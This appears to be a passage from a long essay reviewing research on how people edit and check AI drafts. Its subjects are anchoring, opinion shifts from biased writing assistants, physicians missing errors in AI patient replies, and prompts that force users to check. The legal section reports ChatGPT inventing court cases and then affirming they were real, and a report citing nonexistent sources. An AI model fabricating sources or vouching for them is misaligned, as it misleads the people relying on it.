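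*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' AI use, covers any material from colleagues that respondents suspected was AI-generated, not only polished drafts. Of 299 respondents, 55 per cent had handled such material, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. They would have spent some of that time reading their colleagues' work anyway, and some of the material may have been good.

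Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (2026) attributes workslop to unclear instructions from leaders to use AI and to overwhelmed teams, so senders are not necessarily lazy. Still, in Lockey and Gillespie's survey of workers in 47 countries, 66 per cent of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 64 per cent expected the sender to read and verify the work before sending it. About 19 per cent complained that when senders skipped this step, recipients had to do it. One respondent objected to polished but unverified drafts because "the confident tone hides that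 nobody has checked the specifics".

Their answers also suggest that the wording of a label matters. Seventeen people accepted rough AI output if the sender said that it was rough and what it was for. One gave the example of a note that calls the work a prototype, asks for opinions and lists what the sender will check next. Fourteen others resented labels that only asked them to verify AI-generated content, because they thought the sender should have done that. These are small numbers from one company, but the difference makes sense. A manager who writes "early draft, I still have to check the overtime figures against the report" tells a colleague which figures are unchecked and who will check them, while a colleague who is told only "AI-generated, please verify" has to check all forty pages.

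### The penalty for disclosing AI use

Telling a colleague that AI wrote a draft could help them decide how closely to check it, but people who disclose this may be judged more harshly. In spring 2026, Atlassian asked 961 US knowledge workers to judge the same email, which summarized a business proposal, with a short note on how a colleague had produced it. Those who were told that AI was involved were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague "10x lazier". That ratio may make the difference sound larger than it is, since the laziness figure could have been very low among people who were not told about AI.

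When the colleague's note said that AI had helped to support the team and client, 51 per cent would recommend the colleague, compared with 43 per cent when the note said that AI had saved time. Both figures were lower than for colleagues who never mentioned AI. The laziness penalty almost disappeared among people who said their workplace celebrated AI use, but Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces, so other differences between the groups might explain this. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Reif and colleagues that found a similar penalty, with people seeing AI users as less competent and less motivated.

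Survey results differ on how often workers hide their use of AI. In a separate Atlassian survey, nearly 80 per cent of workers said they were open with managers and peers about using it. In Lockey and Gillespie's survey, 61 per cent had avoided revealing it. Both results can be true, because someone who is usually open may still have hidden it once.

An author who wants criticism without the penalty for disclosing AI use can write "early draft" and not mention the AI. In Atlassian's first experiment, work with that label received slightly higher ratings for effort. Readers then know that the work may change, but they may look for the faults of an unfinished human draft, such as gaps and clumsy sentences, which slide six doesn't have. A colleague who knew that a tool had condensed the report would have more reason to ask whether the 12 per cent fall applied to all three offices.

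## How a draft steers the person who edits it

Anchoring can affect attentive editors as well as careless ones. For example, it can lead a manager to correct a figure on a slide but keep the slide. Keeping a roughly right sentence takes less effort than thinking of another, and someone reading a draft from top to bottom has little reason to ask whether a different point belongs there.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece while AI suggestions appeared at the cursor. The interviewers replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. Many writers had stopped working out their own views and instead decided whether they agreed with the suggestion. They often accepted text because it did not contradict their views, then reworded it. One described the result as "the same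 ideas, but just written differently". The writers felt in control because they could reject or change anything, though they could not choose which ideas the tool offered.

### Wording, errors and gaps that carry over

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* shows in detail what people keep when they edit AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. Thirty people who had never written audio description each described five YouTube videos of about two minutes, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. Two drafts were basic, made with little more than an instruction to describe the scene. The other two were guided drafts, for which the AI also had professional guidelines, a transcript and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

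Guided drafts took about 14 minutes to edit and basic drafts about 31. Writing from scratch, measured only on the easier cooking videos, took 38 minutes. Participants deleted an average of 11.3 descriptions from each basic draft, mostly because they repeated others, and 1.1 from each guided draft. On the researchers' measure, which counts changes to timing as well as to text, 67 per cent of the finished work came from the AI with basic drafts and 93 per cent with guided ones. Participants still added actions that the drafts had missed, split long descriptions and rewrote flat statements as instructions.

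Participants sometimes repeated the draft's faults while improving it. For a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, the basic draft called the heroine, Rapunzel, "the woman". One participant noticed that the draft left out her hiding place and added a sentence about it, but also called her "the woman". This is a single example, and nobody described that clip from scratch, so we don't know how many people would have used her name without seeing the draft.

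Editors missed spatial errors more often. In an origami video, participants corrected the draft where it called a horizontal fold diagonal, but 12 of the 13 editors didn't fix a sentence that gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90. In a neuroscience lesson, only two of 15 revised a sentence that misstated which part of a neuron was circled. Someone writing the origami instruction from scratch would have to look at the turn to describe it, whereas an editor can read the sentence, see the paper turn and move on.

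The best evidence about omissions comes from a recipe video that showed the words "1/2 tsp baking powder" on screen. Both AI drafts left this out. Of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, 14 included it, compared with five of the eight who edited the guided draft and one of the six who edited the basic one. The groups are small and the researchers picked the example after seeing the edits, but the gap between 14 of the 16 writers and six of the 14 editors is unlikely to be chance. Editors of the basic draft also had far more to correct, which may have distracted them. All of these people had the missing words in front of them as they watched, whereas the manager would have to open the report at page 31 to see what the draft left out.

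### What survives heavy editing

Novices may not know what to fix, but more experienced editors also leave much of a draft in place. Hazra and colleagues found in an experiment that editors changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed keystroke records from that experiment, covering 869 editing sessions on abstracts for 45 computer science papers. Each paper had a human-written and an AI-written abstract. They scored the texts before and after editing on 25 linguistic measures, grouped into five qualities.

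Before editing, the AI abstracts were clearer about who did what and had better-structured sentences. The human abstracts were more coherent, connecting ideas and introducing new information better across sentences. Editors made an average of 300 edits per session, but all three differences remained. The only reliable changes were in the AI abstracts, which became more concise but less clear about who did what.

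After editing, the human abstracts still had weaker sentences and the AI abstracts still had weaker coherence, so a first version seems to constrain editors whoever wrote it. A lasting difference in style is not an error, and reviewers accepted the two kinds of abstract about equally often. But weak coherence matters in a longer document, because an editor usually has to move or rewrite several sentences to repair it. Da Silva and colleagues found that only 19 per cent of bursts of editing reworked the text this broadly, while most changed a phrase.

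Telling people that AI wrote a text may lead them to change its wording and leave its structure alone. Among editors with a master's degree or higher, the share of restructuring edits in AI abstracts was 16 percentage points lower when they knew the source, and the share of edits that replaced words in place was 19 points higher. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. The shift may have done no harm, since replacing words improved weak passages more than restructuring did.

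### Suggestions built from the user's own highlights

If a draft steers people towards the tool's priorities, one possible remedy is to build it from material the user has chosen. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 46 people. Each read two newspaper articles that took opposite sides on a topic such as vaping, then wrote an essay of 350 to 500 words. They could ask an AI for claims, evidence or rebuttals and insert the text it produced, but it did not write the whole essay at once. For 24 people the AI drew only on passages they had highlighted, and for the other 22 on the full articles. Everyone knew which of these their AI was using.

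| Average per person | Full articles | Own highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Reading time | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Edits made | 1,847 | 588 |
| Unchanged AI words as a share of the essay | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |

People whose highlights fed the AI read for longer but edited much less and felt less like the author. Qin and colleagues think these people were highlighting to give the AI material, and no longer to sort out what mattered. They marked nearly half of the text, which fits that explanation. Within this group, those who highlighted more also accepted a larger share of the AI's text and reported less ownership.

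The researchers call the fourth measure in the table "AI reliance", but it counts every AI word left unchanged, whether good or bad, and they did not grade the essays. Some participants may have edited less because the suggestions suited them better. The manager's case shows the risk more clearly. A manager who highlights the 12 per cent figure and skips page 31 will get a deck without the warning, and may be less likely to suspect that something is missing because they chose the highlights themselves.

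### Influence on the writer's opinions

A draft can also affect its editor's beliefs. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, using a tool that suggested continuations as people typed. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

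People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their sentences, although they wrote 63 per cent of them entirely by themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. The effect on the posts was largest among people who finished quickly, but it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes writing. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

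Bhat and colleagues later traced topics through 1,291 of these sessions. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in text the writer wrote without the assistant were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun. But that can't explain why people randomly given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. Suggestions could also influence a writer's choice of subject when the writer rejected them. Two of the people interviewed disliked the assistant's view and wrote rebuttals to it.

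*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. According to Scientific American, warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, perhaps because people had helped write the biased view.

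How far this applies to complete drafts is uncertain. The effect might be weaker when someone only reads through a draft, because they take less part in writing it. But *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender bias, cites earlier work in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones. The researchers in the social media experiments also deliberately made their assistants one-sided, which an ordinary drafting tool would seldom be.

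Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied whole paragraphs written by ordinary chatbots. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. An AI then wrote its own paragraph from one of these, which the participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. Although they had just written out their own views, they changed only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63 per cent of the time.

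Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. About half of those who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than the one they had written. They may sometimes have been right, since a hesitant paragraph can understate a firm view. The study did not test whether the writers' opinions changed.

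Röttger and colleagues also tested three remedies. Pop-up warnings that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not reliably change how often people edited, and instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not help either. In the third, the AI generated several paragraphs, and software trained on the earlier ratings picked the one likely to come closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity by 55 per cent, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. The chosen paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and confident, qualities writers had liked in the other AI paragraphs.

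### Comments in place of rewritten text

Another approach is for the tool to comment on a text and leave the rewriting to the author. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) built a Microsoft Word add-in that does this. The user asks for a check of verb tenses, for example, and the tool attaches short comments to the relevant words. (The name refers to this attachment, not to anchoring bias.) The researchers compared the add-in with a chat window beside the document, which gave long answers that users could paste in.

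Twenty-two university students used both versions to revise average-quality sample essays from an American college admissions test, with eight minutes for each essay. With each version they revised one essay for grammar and wording and another for argument and organization.

| Average | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, wording task | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, organization task | 186 | 69 |
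| Share of document changed, wording task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 52 | 81 |

Students felt more in control with comments and were much more likely to say that they were the main contributor to the revision. They also found the work considerably harder. One student said that with chat they "just copy-pasted the whole revised essay", while the comments made them think about each change. In the organization task, the share of the document that changed did not differ reliably between the two versions, so the more selective editing showed up mainly in small corrections.

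Lou and colleagues conclude that the revisions were of comparable quality, but they report no measure of quality. They also didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so the smaller pastes don't show that students rejected more bad suggestions. The students were revising strangers' essays, and may have cared less about the wording than they would have in their own.

The manager would have to make some slides before getting comments of this kind, which takes time that the generated deck was meant to save. A comment could then point out that the 12 per cent fall came from one office, and the manager would decide how to reword the slide. But comments also steer attention, and a manager with ten minutes left may deal with each one and never reread the slides that have none.

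## Errors that reviewers miss in professional drafts

The people who overlooked errors in the origami and neuroscience videos were novices. Experts might be expected to do better, and medicine is a good place to test this. Many health systems let patients write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and more than 100 systems now use AI tools to draft replies. The clinician can edit and send the draft or write a reply from scratch.

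In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

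PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. At least 13 of them (65 per cent) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent each flawed draft unchanged, so at least a fifth must have edited each one and still left the error in.

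Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent called them safe to use. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a reply with a serious error.

With only 20 physicians, the true rate of missing an error could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 per cent. The experiment also had no group who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the blood clot without a draft, though some probably would have. The misspelt drug name, however, was already in the draft, so a physician starting from a blank page would not have had that typo to correct.

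The four errors also require different kinds of checking. A careful reader can find the misspelling in the draft itself, and a physician who keeps up with vaccination guidance can spot the outdated advice. The reply about the child with ketoacidosis reads like sensible advice about a stomach virus, so to find the error the physician has to go back to the child's symptoms and make a diagnosis, and only five of the 20 flagged it.

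### Drafts in working clinics

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues studied an early live system at UC San Diego Health in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who received none. Across 10,679 replies, having drafts increased reading time by 21.8 per cent and reply length by 17.9 per cent. Writing time fell by 5.9 per cent, which could easily be chance.

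The researchers suggest that physicians took longer because they had two texts to read, and perhaps because they were looking for invented content. In the group that started first, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. These timings don't measure how carefully physicians checked the drafts. Five extra seconds is too short to read a 100-word draft, let alone check it against a medical record, but some physicians ignored the drafts, and those who used one could keep checking it while they edited, which the software counted as writing time.

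Some physicians did check. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the first sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and asked the patient to come in for an examination. By default, the system added a statement to the message that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" it, whether the physician had rewritten the draft or barely looked at it.

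In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York over 11 months. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4 per cent, and rose from 12 to 20 per cent after changes to the tool's instructions. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. The researchers think that constantly reviewing text, much of it irrelevant, may have put people off (NYU, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*). Even so, the time spent on messages fell by about 7 per cent.

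These results are typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports low use, inconsistent time savings and near-universal editing in the live trials.

A Dartmouth study helps to explain why clinicians reject so many drafts. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 144,000 portal conversations and tested the models' drafts on 700 messages. They compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the study as an analysis of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies, but the hospital did not allow the researchers' models to answer live messages.

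The best models would have reduced editing by only 25 to 26 per cent, but one clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, did no better, at 24 per cent. Much of the mismatch between drafts and replies therefore comes from differences in judgement and style between competent people, and a draft that a physician would largely rewrite may contain no error. The researchers also didn't time anyone, so the headline's claim about doctors' time is still a prediction.

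The comparison is more worrying when broken down by the kinds of content in the drafts. The AI column averages three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, without special instructions or training.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
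| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The drafts often gave an answer where a clinician would have asked a question. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft said the drug might require changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the advice about diet is obviously false, so a reviewer who reads only the draft has no reason to question it. This weakness is at least partly fixable. When Seegmiller and colleagues trained the models on examples of good replies, the share of drafts that asked about symptoms rose to 29 per cent.

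### How low use and missed errors fit together

Clinicians who are quick to reject drafts they dislike can still be poor at checking the ones they keep. In a working clinic, a physician can glance at a wordy draft and start again within seconds, but finding a missed diagnosis in a draft that looks good means working through the patient's case. Ignoring most drafts is therefore not evidence that clinicians check more carefully than the physicians in the experiment.

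How many errors reviewers could miss depends partly on how often drafts contain them. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of an automated checker on 1,570 drafts from Stanford's portal. The versions flagged 22 and 20 per cent of the drafts. A physician then reviewed 100 drafts, half of which the checker had flagged, and found errors in 57. The checker must therefore have passed at least seven drafts with errors, so the true error rate may be higher than its figures. However, the errors included breaches of clinic procedure and poor tone as well as dangerous advice.

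Suppose a clinic generates 1,000 drafts and clinicians use 194 of them, roughly the New York rate. If a fifth of those are flawed, that is about 39 drafts. If clinicians miss two-thirds of the flaws, about 26 faulty replies will reach patients, even though clinicians ignored more than 800 drafts.

The real number could well be lower, because clinicians probably discard drafts with obvious faults. The drafts they keep would then be the plausible ones, whose errors are harder to find. One physician in San Diego reported using drafts most when covering for colleagues, because they didn't know those patients as well and had less need to customize the message. Physicians are also least likely to notice that something is missing when they don't know the patient well.

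### Invented sources in court and in a government report

Lawyers have missed errors that were much easier to check. In 2023, two New York lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, one of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. The judge fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Looking up each case in a legal database would have taken a few minutes.

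The problem has since become common. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has kept growing. Many involve people who represented themselves without legal training. The count doesn't measure how often AI-drafted filings contain invented cases, because it includes only the filings that an opponent or a judge caught, and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

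The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar failure with a report it sold to the Australian government for about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that the review contained references to nonexistent academic work and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

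Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book he was sure she had never written. To a reader outside the field, the reference would have looked normal. A long reference list, like a polished layout, used to be some evidence of work, but an AI drafting tool can produce one without anyone having read the sources.

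### Why people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking about the result.

In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and many people say the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5). Participants with AI could consult a chatbot whenever they wished. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

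In the first experiment, people working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answers were correct and 31.5 per cent when they were wrong. The chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, though about half of its answers were wrong.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2 per cent of the time. This figure excludes the nearly half of puzzles on which people with access to the chatbot chose not to ask it. It also overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one they were most likely to think of themselves. The drop of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Adopting a wrong answer also doesn't prove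 that someone didn't think, since they may have tried to check it and found the explanation convincing.

How often people caught the chatbot's errors depended considerably on the conditions. In one experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, and they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6 per cent of cases, about a third of the usual rate. In another, people who received a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among people who received neither. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which one helped. Physicians and managers usually have something at stake already, but they seldom find out straight away that a draft was wrong.

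Puzzles with one short answer are also very different from drafts. A reader can check a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle with one sum, whereas the physicians had to reconsider a diagnosis.

Evidence from ordinary work is closer to drafting but weaker in other ways. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own. Their reasons for not checking included lacking time, thinking the task was unimportant and not knowing how to improve the output.

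All of this is self-reported. People may not remember how hard they thought, and someone who missed an error couldn't report it. The link between confidence and effort could also be harmless, because it makes sense to check less when the tool is good at the task. Shaw and Nave likewise point out that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as partly a choice about costs and benefits. They ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made the answer much easier to check than solving the maze themselves. A larger reward for being right also reduced overreliance. A simple rule in the same spirit is that a check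 is worth making when:

chance of a flaw × chance of finding it × loss avoided > cost of checking

If a figure like the 12 per cent fall on slide six of the manager's deck has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, and presenting a misleading figure would lead to five hours of corrections and apologies for the manager, it is worth checking. Tracing the figure to its page in the report takes four minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of exposing the problem if there is one. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.90 × 300 minutes, or 27 minutes, which is well above the four minutes spent checking.

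Rereading the slide without opening the report takes only 30 seconds, but because the slide is clear and consistent, there is perhaps a 1 per cent chance that rereading will reveal that the figure came from one office. The expected saving is 18 seconds, which is less time than the check takes. People in a hurry are likely to choose this kind of check because it is quick and feels like reviewing. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases it had given him made the same mistake.

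People have to guess most of the numbers in the rule, and overtrust leads them to underestimate the chance of a flaw. By any reasonable estimate, the lawyers should have looked up the cases they cited. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT told the court that he had not realized it could invent cases.

The rule can also fail to protect people when one person does the checking and another is harmed by a missed error. A physician who spends two extra minutes on each of 30 messages gives up an hour, while most of the benefit goes to the few patients whose drafts were wrong. A physician who counts only their own time and risk may check too little, even if they estimate every probability correctly.

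### When errors become rare

Better models produce fewer flaws but may also make the remaining ones harder to find. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were sound. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every physician saw the same mixture of drafts. The figures below are invented to show what would happen if reviewers became much less careful as a tool improved.

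| Per 1,000 drafts | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of flaws missed | 50% | 80% |
| Flawed drafts sent | 100 (10%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Flaws caught | 100 | 4 |

Although reviewers miss a much larger share of the flaws, the number of flawed drafts sent falls by 84 per cent. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 20 flawed drafts in 1,000 would be sent, a fifth of the earlier number. This is good news for routine messages, such as appointment confirmations, because the errors do little harm. A patient who gets the wrong time will usually call to ask.

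The better tool also makes general checking much harder to justify. If each draft takes a minute to review, reviewers spend 10 minutes for every flaw they catch with the weaker tool and 250 minutes, or just over four hours, with the better one. By the rule, such a check is worth making only if catching a flaw saves more than that. A reviewer who stops reading appointment messages is then using their time sensibly. But if the habit carries over to messages about chest pain or a sick child, the reviewer may miss an error whose harm far outweighs four hours of review.

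The better tool could even increase total harm. The weaker tool lets through 6.25 times as many flawed drafts, so the better tool would do more harm overall if each remaining error were, on average, more than 6.25 times as harmful. This could happen if new models eliminated misspellings and clumsy wording but still missed unusual diagnoses. Even if the errors were no worse, a clinic would send out more of them if the improvement led it to send more than 6.25 times as many AI-drafted replies.

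There is little evidence yet on which errors disappear first as AI drafts improve. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It used 51 messages from cancer patients to compare drafts from the tool built into a hospital's record software with drafts from two AI systems that the institution managed itself. Clinicians rated the drafts from the institution's systems better overall and easier to edit. The largest gains were in completeness and empathy, while the differences in correctness were smaller, and reviewers still had occasional concerns about the clinical advice. More complete drafts should have fewer dangerous omissions. But if drafts become warmer and more thorough faster than they become correct, busy physicians will have less reason to suspect the errors that remain.

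## Prompts and requirements that make users check a draft

Simply asking people to check does little, as Skitka found in the flight experiments. Some designers therefore build in a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users answer a question, make a choice or at least wait before they can accept the output. An "early draft" label or the bars in Welzel and Vincent's editor, by contrast, let users carry on without thinking.

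The idea of prompting people to check their judgments comes from medicine. Doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis or make themselves rule out an alternative, because many diagnostic errors come from biased thinking rather than ignorance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this approach to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each recommendation but form a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, better explanations of the AI's advice would not help, because few people would read them closely.

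In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and pick a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Others had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before they saw the advice. The table covers only the meals that the AI got wrong.

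| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing functions clearly helped people choose what to remove, but people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI. The drop from 30 to 26 per cent on the full decision could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit may also have come from people who never clicked the button and so never saw the wrong advice. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people with forcing functions did about as well as people given immediate advice.

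Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. But someone inclined to trust AI will probably both like the system and follow its mistakes, so this correlation doesn't prove that forcing functions made people dislike the system. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing functions and 3.91 without, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with them and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing functions more complex. The dislike seems to have been mild, but a company that chose features by user ratings could still drop the ones that reduce overreliance.

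The benefit of forcing functions may also depend on the user. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing what to remove.

### Giving a reason for each decision

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a forcing function on people's own writing. Students in a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. The researchers then had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, generate four sound and four flawed suggestions for each proposal. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted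 the possible results, and the last would have obscured the hypothesis with background information.

All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. In the main comparison of 129 of them, half accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
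| Decision only (65 students) | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and reason (64 students) | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

The gap measures how well students told good suggestions from bad ones. It would be zero for someone who accepted suggestions at random and 100 points for someone who made every decision correctly. Requiring students to give reasons nearly tripled the gap because they rejected more of the flawed suggestions. They accepted fewer suggestions with each of the four flaws, while the small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance. If the requirement had only made students more suspicious, they would probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too.

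Students often gave superficial reasons. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion. About 16 per cent of those who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not have to, a difference just short of statistical significance.

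Some students rejected the made-up theory for poor reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. One asked why they would include evidence against their own side, though a good proposal might do so. The 18 might have accepted an equally fictitious theory that supported their argument, but an overreliance rate would count them as having checked successfully.

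The researchers gave a third group of 62 students the usual arrangement in commercial tools, which list their suggestions and offer to make all the changes at once. These students could accept all, reject all or accept some. A configuration error prevented those who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so their later choices are unusable. The group's first choices are still valid, and 32 per cent accepted everything, compared with 31 per cent of the students who decided on each suggestion separately. Splitting one decision into eight apparently does little unless people also have to think about each one.

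Tao and colleagues attribute the benefit to having to explain a decision, but their experiment can't separate the effect of explaining from that of the extra time it takes. A group that spent as long writing something unrelated to the suggestions would have helped settle the question. The researchers also didn't grade the revised proposals. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than students would normally see, so we can infer little about everyday use from the acceptance rates themselves.

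### Questions about the plan behind a draft

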